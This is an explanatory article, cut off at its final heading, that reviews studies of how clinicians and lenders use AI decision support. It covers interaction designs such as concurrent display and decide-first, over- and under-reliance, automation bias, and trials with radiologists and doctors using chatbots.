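# AI decision support in healthcare and finance: the interaction designs that have been tried and how they performed

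## What is AI decision support, and what forms does it take?

AI decision support is software that informs or proposes a decision for which a person remains responsible. For example, a radiographer might read an X-ray with the help of an image-recognition program, or a mortgage lender might run an application through a credit-risk model. The software may be a statistical model built for one task or a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can read case notes and answer in ordinary language. In either case, the person can depart from the recommendation, which is called an override.

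Fracture detection is one clinical use of AI decision support. According to Digital Health's *NICE recommends use of AI to detect broken bones on X-rays*, missed fractures are the most common diagnostic error in emergency departments, with missed or delayed diagnosis in around 3% to 10% of cases. In January 2025, NICE, the body that advises England's health service on treatments and technologies, issued guidance allowing urgent-care departments to use four AI products that help staff find fractures, provided that evidence about the products continues to be collected. Lowden (2024) reported in *Using AI platforms to detect fractures given NICE approval* that NICE, in its draft guidance, wanted a radiologist, radiographer or other trained professional to review the X-rays.

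The lending case comes from Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from American lenders. Lenders submit applications to its program Desktop Underwriter, which assesses the credit risk and returns a recommendation. According to Fannie Mae's *B3-2-07, Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023), "Refer with Caution" means that the risk of serious delinquency (payments long overdue) is higher than the company accepts for loans approved through the program. Where the rules allow, the lender can still underwrite the loan manually by doing the whole risk assessment itself. The program also flags possible inconsistencies in the file, but under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide* the lender is responsible for the accuracy of the information whether or not the program flags anything.

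Both decisions are high-stakes. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2001) used that term for decisions that carry large possible losses, financial or emotional, and are hard to reverse. They had in mind people choosing their own therapies and investments. In professional decision support, much of the harm usually also falls on someone other than the user. If a radiographer misses a fracture, the patient is the one injured. A lender who wrongly rejects an applicant loses one customer, while the applicant may lose a house. The lender may also never discover the mistake, since nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

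### Seven patterns of interaction

A hospital could set up the same fracture detector to mark an image as soon as the file opens, to hold the mark back until the radiographer has recorded a reading, or to show it only on request. In *Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet*, Gomez and colleagues (2025) proposed a common vocabulary for such arrangements. They reviewed 105 articles in which people made complete decisions with AI help, broke each procedure into small steps (the AI predicts, the person requests, the person decides) and noted the order of the steps. Some articles tested more than one procedure, so the review yielded 131 sequences, in which seven patterns recurred.

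In AI-first assistance, the person sees the case and the AI's answer together, as when a doctor opens a chest X-ray and sees a suggested diagnosis beside it. The name is slightly misleading, because the answer does not come before the case, and "concurrent display" is more accurate. AI-follow assistance is a decide-first design, in which the person records a judgement before seeing the AI's answer. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that shows eye doctors the AI's findings on lesions only after they submit their own.

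Secondary assistance gives the user information relevant to a decision, but not the answer itself. In peer-to-peer lending, where individuals lend to one another through a website, the AI may estimate a borrower's risk and leave the investor to decide whether to lend. This can be hard to distinguish from AI-first assistance. Gomez and colleagues also classified as secondary a system that labels a pregnant woman's risk of diabetes "high" or "low", which a clinician could easily read as a diagnosis.

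In request-driven assistance, the AI offers help only when the user asks. Someone looking for a house, for instance, can search alone or ask the system to propose one that meets their requirements. Users requested the AI's solution itself in 14 sequences, but the request was optional in only three. In the other 11, they had to request the solution and could choose only when to do so.

In AI-guided dialogue, the AI asks the questions. For example, a telemedicine program asks a patient about symptoms and then offers possible diagnoses. In user-guided adjustment, the user changes something and the AI's output changes in response. A clinician might alter a laboratory value to see how the predicted risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) changes. Sheng and colleagues caution that blood pressure and heart rate often rise together, so a user who changes only one in this kind of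 what-if analysis may get an inaccurate prediction. Other systems of this type use the user's corrections to improve the model later.

The last pattern is delegation, in which a person or an AI hands a decision to the other. For example, an investor may let an AI invest part of a fund without seeing its choices beforehand. An AI can also decide some cases and pass the rest to a person, which is called deferral.

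Real systems mix these patterns. Desktop Underwriter's recommendation is an answer, or close to one, to the lender's question. Its messages about inconsistencies are secondary assistance because they point to something worth checking and don't affect the recommendation.

Gomez and colleagues counted the patterns across all fields and within each:

| Pattern | All fields | Healthcare | Finance and business |
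|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first | 67 | 14 | 6 |
| AI-follow | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Request-driven | 25 | 4 | 3 |
| Secondary assistance | 16 | 7 | 4 |
| User-guided adjustment | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Delegation | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| AI-guided dialogue | 6 | 1 | 2 |

The first column adds up to more than 131 because one sequence can contain several patterns. Five more healthcare sequences fitted none of the seven patterns. About half of all sequences were AI-first. The second most common pattern in healthcare was secondary assistance, which suits users who have the expertise to interpret a risk score. The finance column covers less of finance than its heading suggests. Of its 15 tasks, seven concerned housing, such as estimating a price, three were loan assessments, two were stock trading or investment, and none was fraud investigation. The counts also cover only what researchers tested, often with lay participants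 and simulated AI, which may differ considerably from what hospitals and banks have installed.

The search covered studies from 2013 to June 2023, before most studies of LLMs. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025, 29 of them on medicine, and found 17 roles for an LLM in human decisions. Some match the older patterns. For example, an LLM that gives a second opinion after the doctor has formed one is a form of AI-follow assistance. Other roles depend on fluent language, such as arguing against the choice a person has just made, or raising the relevant considerations without giving an answer. The LLM had at least two roles in 48 of the papers.

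LLMs also change who designs the interaction. The developer of a conventional risk model decides what goes in and when the result appears, but the user of a chatbot writes the question. Chappidi and colleagues cite evidence that even incidental details of wording, such as pronouns and syntax, can alter the output. A doctor can also use the same software in different ways, asking for possible diagnoses ("what could this be?") or asking it to check one they already have in mind ("this is pneumonia, isn't it?").

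### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behavior. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) distinguishes over-reliance from feelings and attitudes, and also counts delegating tasks that people should have kept as over-reliance. A doctor may distrust a program and still follow it at the end of a long shift because checking takes time. Under-reliance gets less attention but can do as much damage. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) gives the example of a doctor who rejects an accurate AI diagnosis, which could lead to the patient's death.

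In an invented example of how the two errors combine, an AI answers yes or no to whether each of 100 X-rays shows a fracture. It is right in 85 cases and wrong in 15. The person using it rejects 17 of the right answers and follows 9 of the wrong ones.

| | Person follows the AI | Person rejects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (85 cases) | 68 correct | 17 wrong (under-reliance) |
| AI wrong (15 cases) | 9 wrong (over-reliance) | 6 correct |

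With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one produces the right one. The final accuracy is therefore 68 + 6 = 74%, which is 11 points below the AI alone. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, the person rejects a share *u* of its right answers and follows a share *o* of its wrong ones, then

final accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

Here the under-reliance rate *u* is 20% and the over-reliance rate *o* is 60%. Under-reliance still causes more errors, 17 compared with 9, because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong. If this person had caught all 15 of the AI's errors but still rejected 17 right answers, they would have scored 83%, which is below the AI's 85%. To be more accurate than the AI, a person has to reject more wrong answers than right ones, and a better AI gives fewer wrong answers to reject. These figures don't prove that the AI did harm, because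 74% would be an improvement if the person would have scored 70% unaided.

The rate of agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. The person in the example agreed with the AI in 77 of 100 cases, but their final accuracy could have been anywhere from 62% to 92%, depending on which 77 cases those were. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish reliance from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly.

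The person in the table agreed with the AI on nine wrong answers, but might have given some of them without it. To find out, a researcher needs to record the person's judgement before the AI gives its advice. Two further measures use this first judgement. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's right answer, and relative self-reliance measures how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI's advice is wrong. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 recorded a first judgement. AI-follow assistance is therefore a way to study reliance as well as a design for clinics and banks, and Gomez and colleagues think this probably explains much of its popularity in experiments.

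Accuracy treats all errors as equal, so medical studies usually split it into two measures. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Suppose 40 of the 100 X-rays show a fracture. An AI that finds 34 of the 40 and clears 51 of the other 60 has a sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of 85%. Another that finds only 25 fractures but clears all 60 healthy bones is also 85% accurate, but it misses 15 fractures, compared with six for the first. The same measures apply to models that flag likely defaulters. A model with low sensitivity misses loans that will fail, and one with low specificity flags people who would have repaid.

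### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, is one explanation for over-reliance. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong recommendation, for example by putting a sound wrist in plaster because the software marked a fracture. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because no alert came, for example by sending a patient with a broken wrist home. Fannie Mae addresses errors of omission with its rule that a missing message does not change the lender's responsibility.

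*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) calls the bias weak when users never look at contrary evidence within easy reach, and strong when they know of that evidence but follow the system anyway. A screen that puts the evidence in front of users may therefore help with the weak form but do little about the strong one. Some over-reliance involves no bias. If an X-ray is ambiguous and the AI is usually right, following the AI is sensible even though it will sometimes be wrong.

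Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees influences their later judgement. A colleague's remark can have this effect too, so anchoring does not require special respect for machines. In a concurrent display, the AI's answer is on the screen before the person has formed a view, so it can become the anchor. Secondary assistance avoids this by giving no answer, though Gomez and colleagues note that it may not meet the user's needs. In a decide-first design, people start from their own answer, which they can be as reluctant to change as one the AI gave them.

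## What happens when people are shown the AI's answer alongside the case?

In experiments with doctors, showing the AI's answer beside the case has often failed to improve accuracy, and so has free access to a chatbot, where the user chooses what to ask and when. This sometimes happened even when the AI was more accurate than most of the participants. In theory, neither design can reduce the accuracy of someone who knows how far to trust the AI, because they can follow its answer when it is informative and ignore it otherwise.

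### Chest X-rays with and without AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested concurrent display on 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past Stanford patients, used a slider to give the probability of each abnormality, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

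The researchers varied whether the radiologist saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist worked under all four combinations. One group read the same patients under each combination, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's predictions.

The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and works from the image alone. Participants knew this, and before starting they also received figures on the model's accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

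The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it would give the higher probability to the one with the abnormality about 85% of the time. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between radiologists' predictions and the panel's answer by 4%.

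The average was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave an abnormality a very low probability, and did harm when the probability was in the middle range. Radiologists who would otherwise have been unsure did better with the AI, while those who would have been confident that nothing was wrong did worse. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it. Offering some participants a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

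The AI had useful information to add to what the radiologists could see, but they combined it badly with their own judgment. When Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the radiologists' unaided probabilities with the AI's, the result was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists and more accurate than the AI alone.

### Two errors in weighing the AI's evidence

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The evidence enters as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that evidence is among people with the disease than among people without it. Then

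new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The AI then gives an output that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. The new odds are 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50%.

The first error Agarwal and colleagues found is giving the AI's evidence too little weight, which they call automation neglect. A radiologist who gives it half weight in effect uses the square root of the likelihood ratio, 2 instead of 4. The odds then rise only to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

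The second error, signal dependence neglect, is treating the AI's evidence as independent of one's own. The radiologist and the AI have looked at the same image. If the AI's output reflects the same faint shadow that led the radiologist to say 20%, it mostly repeats what the radiologist already knows. The true ratio, accounting for that overlap, might be only 1.5, making the correct odds 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, a probability of 27%. A radiologist who treats the two readings as independent will give too high an estimate.

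| How the radiologist treats the AI's output | Ratio used | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| As independent, at full weight | 4 | 50% |
| As independent, at half weight | 2 | 33% |
| With the overlap taken into account | 1.5 | 27% |

In this example the errors partly offset each other, because half weight leaves the radiologist closer to the correct 27% than full weight does. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more without teaching them about the overlap could therefore make their judgements worse.

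To estimate the actual weights, the researchers used a more general form of the rule:

log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio) + *d* × log(prior odds).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a ratio that accounts for the overlap. The best fit to the radiologists' behavior was *b* = 0.26, *d* = 0.88 and a ratio that ignored the overlap. They gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and their own judgement nearly full weight.

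Giving the AI's answer too little weight cannot by itself explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a person who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right probability. Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a worrying image and puts the chance at 50%. The AI gives 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, this looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. A radiologist who treated it as independent evidence would go up to 79%, or to 58% if they gave it a quarter of the weight. But the AI analysed the same image and produced a lower figure, which may well be a reason to go down.

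When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although Bayes' rule would have lowered them. In 22.5% of readings, the ratio that ignored the overlap pointed in the opposite direction to the correct ratio, and showing the AI's prediction reduced accuracy in those readings.

The experiment was limited because it used historical cases, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers, and because participants had little time to learn the AI's tendencies. Agarwal and colleagues also leave open whether the results apply to generative AI. For image classifiers of this kind, they propose splitting cases between radiologists and the AI instead of having both work on each one.

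### When the AI's suggestion is wrong

Other experiments give people deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many they follow. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists placed each mammogram in a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding is. When the suggestions were correct, accuracy was about 80% at every level of experience. When they were wrong, it fell to about 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced ones and 45% among the most experienced.

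Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so this experiment doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. A smaller experiment on brain scans included that comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 cases, both with and without AI. Among scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones.

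In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with an LLM. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which two radiologists checked and corrected. Twenty trainee radiologists then read the reports. Each report came with an "AI estimated malignancy risk" and a short interpretation. Every case had one version with a sensible estimate and another with a wrong one, typically about 40 percentage points away. Each trainee saw only one version of a case.

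Junior trainees recommended the right next step in 77% of cases with a sensible estimate, but only 45% with a wrong one. For cancers the figures were 92% and 48%, so juniors given a falsely reassuring estimate recommended the wrong follow-up for about half of the cancers. Senior trainees, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did about equally well with either kind of estimate (91% and 89%). They also noticed the wrong estimates more readily, giving them a median confidence rating of 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3 among the juniors. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each group had ten people and the cases were presented as text instead of images. The seniors' robustness may also not extend to harder cases, since even very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were wrong more often than not when the advice was wrong.

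These findings seem to conflict with those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Part of the difference is in what the experiments measure. Even sensible users sometimes accept a reliable AI's mistakes, so a high error rate on wrong suggestions does not show that people rely on it too much overall. The advice also differs in form, since a radiologist given a probability of 40% still has to make a judgement but can simply copy a ready-made category. Finally, about half of the estimates in the breast-imaging simulation were wrong. An AI that inaccurate would be useless in a clinic, and users who kept receiving feedback on their cases would probably learn to distrust it.

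### Results from working clinics

Concurrent display has done better in colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the live video. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. In another trial, by Wang and colleagues with 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% with the software and 20.3% without it. The gain in Repici's trial came mainly from growths smaller than 10 mm, and neither trial measured whether fewer people went on to develop cancer.

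One likely reason is that a mark on a video is easy to check. The doctor looks at the spot and either sees a growth or does not, and a false alarm usually takes a few seconds to dismiss. A radiologist who sees "pneumonia, 40%" has no comparable check, because the only image available is the X-ray that prompted the doubt.

Reliance can also change as people get used to a system. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged cases, while others accepted nearly all of them.

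The radiologists' growing agreement with the AI could mean they had learned it was reliable or had stopped checking so carefully. Patient death rates did not change, which is reassuring, but a modest rise in missed clots or unnecessary treatment might not affect them. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, with no change in diagnostic speed. The paper concludes that the AI improved workflow without compromising outcomes.

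### Doctors with a chatbot

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues reported an early trial of chatbot access using GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. In late 2023, they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use the chatbot as well as their usual resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and the other half had only those resources.

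Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so a modest benefit remains possible. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

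The doctors thus gained almost nothing from access to a model that far outscored them when it worked alone. Goh and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was how the doctors worded their questions. For the model-only condition, the researchers had refined a prompt and pasted in the whole case. The doctors wrote their own questions, and 16 of the 25 in the chatbot group had previously used such tools less than once a month or never. The researchers suggest training doctors to write prompts, or building good prompts into hospital software. A later trial that structured the exchange between doctor and chatbot did find an improvement. The scoring may also have widened the gap, since an LLM can fill in a form about three diagnoses more thoroughly than a doctor with ten minutes per case. GPT-4's 92% is its score on that form, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly.

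ALLIANCE, a rheumatology trial whose preprint appeared in August 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a specialised LLM-based assistant with the CE mark that allows its sale for medical use in the European Union. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), Johannes Knitza and colleagues recruited 82 doctors in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, and gave each three difficult cases from published reports. All the doctors first answered unaided. One group then consulted Prof. Valmed, and the other used conventional tools.

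Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports similar improvements in both groups. The share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% for doctors using Prof. Valmed and from 23.3% to 35.0% for those using conventional tools. Doctors using Prof. Valmed averaged 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 for the other group. Reaching similar accuracy in less than half the time is a benefit for busy doctors.

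Prof. Valmed on its own was right 33.3% of the time, the same as the doctors who used it. Neither ALLIANCE nor Goh's GPT-4 trial found a significant gain in accuracy, but Goh's doctors failed to make use of a model that far outscored them. In ALLIANCE, by contrast, following every suggestion would not have beaten an ordinary search. The trial also had only three cases, so its figures depend heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

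Doctors' confidence was a problem in both arms of ALLIANCE. MedPage Today reports that doctors in the Prof. Valmed group rated their confidence at 39% on average before using the tool, when 22% of their diagnoses were correct, and at 57% afterwards, when 33% were correct. Exploratory analyses found substantial over-reliance on the tool and little under-reliance. A doctor who has become more confident in a wrong diagnosis may be slower to order another test or call a specialist.

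A trial with medical students had a better result. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) found that students with an LLM were significantly more accurate than students with conventional resources, and also more accurate than the LLM alone, so they added something to the model's answers. They took 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the control group. The students may have had more to learn from the LLM than qualified doctors would, but they also spent far more time on each case than the doctors in ALLIANCE did.

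### What does a weaker human add to a stronger model?

By 2026, researchers had moved from comparing LLMs and doctors on written exercises to comparing them on hospital records. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, posted in December 2024 and published in *Science* in April 2026) included a test on records from 76 real emergency department cases. According to the medical reference service epocrates, reviewers who did not know the source of each diagnosis judged the model's to be correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases at initial triage, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. The gap was widest at triage, when the least information was available. The model is now two years old, and its successors are considerably stronger.

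A doctor can still improve on the answers of a more accurate AI, but only by choosing well when to override it. Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases a doctor would be right 70 times and the AI 90 times, and their errors are unrelated. They would disagree in 34 cases, with the AI right in 27 and the doctor in 7. A doctor who overrides the AI in every disagreement would score 70%, and one who never does would score 90%. Overriding it only in the 7 cases where the doctor is right would give 97%, but the doctor's own sense of being right is a poor guide to which cases those are, because the doctor is wrong in most disagreements.

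Human review can therefore lower accuracy. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises this possibility and contrasts it with the American College of Physicians' position that AI should support doctors' judgement rather than replace it. The article advises considering whether a hospital will use an AI alone or with a clinician's review, since the two may perform differently.

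Doctors have the best grounds for overriding the AI when they have information it lacks. In the chest X-ray experiment, this was the clinical history, which improved the radiologists' accuracy but was not given to CheXpert. An LLM given the whole record has the history too, so the doctor's only extra information is what nobody has written down, such as how ill the patient looks or how the patient answers a further question.

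Much of that advantage depends on work people do before the AI gives any answer. In Goh's trial, clinicians had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the results. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model in the emergency cases worked from electronic records that hospital staff had produced and that the physicians also had. An LLM can interpret a case file better than a doctor and still depend on someone to notice and record findings such as a rash.

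## Does it help if the person decides before seeing the AI's answer?

Deciding first can make people less likely to follow the AI when it is wrong. In some experiments it has also made them less likely to follow it when it is right, and doctors who decide first have ended up about as accurate as those who see the AI's answer straight away.

The argument for having people decide first is that they cannot anchor on an answer they have not seen. A radiologist who has already marked a fracture can compare that judgement with the AI's and look again if the two differ. The first answer is also a record of independent judgement, which a hospital or bank can use to check how often the AI changes decisions, whether the changes are improvements, and whether staff could still do the work without the software.

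Deciding first should take longer, since the person decides twice, and it can make people attached to their first answer. According to *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), doctors who wrote a list of possible diagnoses before consulting AMIE, an LLM built for diagnosis, tended to stick to their own list, perhaps partly because the experiment had made them write one.

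Patients may prefer a doctor who decides first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 570 members of the German public to imagine visits to an eye doctor. Participants trusted the doctor's decisions slightly less when the AI suggested a diagnosis than when it only highlighted features of the images. This gap disappeared if the doctor had assessed the images before looking at the AI's output, but the order made no significant difference to people's willingness to follow the advice.

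### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes the person think. Medicine used such steps long before LLMs, for example checklists and pauses to rule out an alternative diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it misidentified the ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals.

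The researchers tried three forcing designs. In the first, participants chose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI. The table shows the share who picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
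|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI but did not eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, participants still did much worse with forcing than with no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than a simple delay.

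Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all meals. Suppose a design raises accuracy by *x* points on cases where the AI is wrong and lowers it by *y* points on cases where the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, then

net gain = (1 − *a*)*x* − *ay*.

The AI was right on 75% of the meals, so the 19-point gain on the meals where it was wrong would by itself have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. The overall gain was only about 1 point, so participants must have done roughly 5 points worse on the meals where the AI was right. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the design raises overall accuracy only if the gain when the AI is wrong is more than three times the loss when it is right. At 90%, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. Forcing people to think for themselves therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as the AI improves.

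Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. The participants were lay people paid $2.50 for a 15-minute task, and a clinician who has to complete the same step dozens of times a day might learn to click through it.

A first attempt can also help with the opposite error, under-reliance. Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026), in *Thinking Twice*, gave 130 people in Britain two brain teasers that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One was the bat-and-ball problem, in which the two cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but 10 comes to mind first. Participants averaged 33% correct with no help and 49% when they could consult ChatGPT from the start. Those who could try each puzzle alone first averaged 38% on that attempt and 67% once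 they had access to ChatGPT.

The people who tried alone first used about twice as many ChatGPT prompts, averaging 1.33 each compared with 0.63. Struggling with a puzzle may have shown them that they needed help. But ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so consulting it more could only improve their scores, and the experiment could not detect over-reliance. They also saw each puzzle twice, which may account for some of their gain.

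### Veterinary radiologists and their first answers

Professionals have settled routines and more reason to trust their own judgement than online volunteers do. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings with help from an AI. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and marked any that scored 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the image, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

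The triangles made it possible to test for anchoring, because a finding that scores 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one that scores 59%, but only the 61% finding gets a triangle. Radiologists with the concurrent display identified 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, compared with 25% and 40% for those who decided first. The triangle therefore influenced radiologists more when they saw it from the start. The difference between the groups came mostly from non-urgent findings. For critical findings, both groups accepted the AI's flags about equally often.

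Radiologists who decided first hardly ever changed their minds, revising only 70 of 10,560 judgements and about 5% of those on which they had initially disagreed with the AI. This seriously weakens the claim that disagreement makes people look again. Radiologists with the concurrent display seem to have taken disagreement more seriously. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the decide-first group, although both figures are imprecise.

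Overall accuracy was 91% with the concurrent display, 90% with the decide-first design and 94% for the AI alone. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. The AI was usually right, so the two-point loss applied to more cases and outweighed the four-point gain. Both differences are uncertain because the study had so few participants.

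Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the experiment did not show the expected slowdown from deciding first, although individuals varied so much that it could have missed a real difference. The decide-first group nevertheless felt that the AI slowed them down, and found it useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. If a hospital adopts a decide-first design, its staff may therefore see little point in the software.

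Evidence from finance is more limited. Fogliato and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen that included predicting loan defaults among its tasks. Asking people for their own prediction first improved their final predictions only marginally.

### A second opinion that compares both answers

The radiologists got a list of scores and had to interpret any disagreement themselves, but an LLM can help with that. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) built a version of GPT-4 that gives its own assessment of a case, then a synthesis that shows which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both and criticises each one. They tested it on 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They used the cases and scoring from the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, in which ordinary chatbot access had made no significant difference.

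In the AI-first group, 27 doctors pasted in the case and saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. They could then choose to see the synthesis. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using conventional resources such as Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. After seeing the AI's assessment and the synthesis, they kept or revised their answers.

| | Average score |
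|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Neither group of doctors beat the AI. The AI's 87% is a mean, so it is the figure to compare with the doctors' averages. Its median score was 89.5%, which the paper's abstract rounds to 90%, and this is the figure to compare with GPT-4's median of 92% in the earlier trial.

Both groups scored significantly higher than the 75% for doctors with conventional resources only. That 75% is the score of the AI-second group's first answers. No group reviewed the cases a second time without AI, so some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from having a second try.

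The 3-point gap between the AI-first and AI-second groups was not significant, but Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Seeing the AI's answer early may therefore have improved the most important parts of doctors' answers, the ones they would act on, though the interval includes gains too small to matter much.

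In the AI-second group, scores on these actionable decisions rose in 36% of cases after the doctor consulted the AI and fell in 8%, nearly always by a single point. There are no equivalent figures for the AI-first group because those doctors never gave an unaided answer.

Cases took an average of 688 seconds when doctors saw the AI's answer second and 631 seconds when they saw it first. This 57-second difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers left out six doctors who had not followed the procedure. The cases were written summaries, and the doctors were volunteers who may have liked AI more than most doctors do. Everett and colleagues describe the trial as exploratory.

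### When the AI anchors on the doctor

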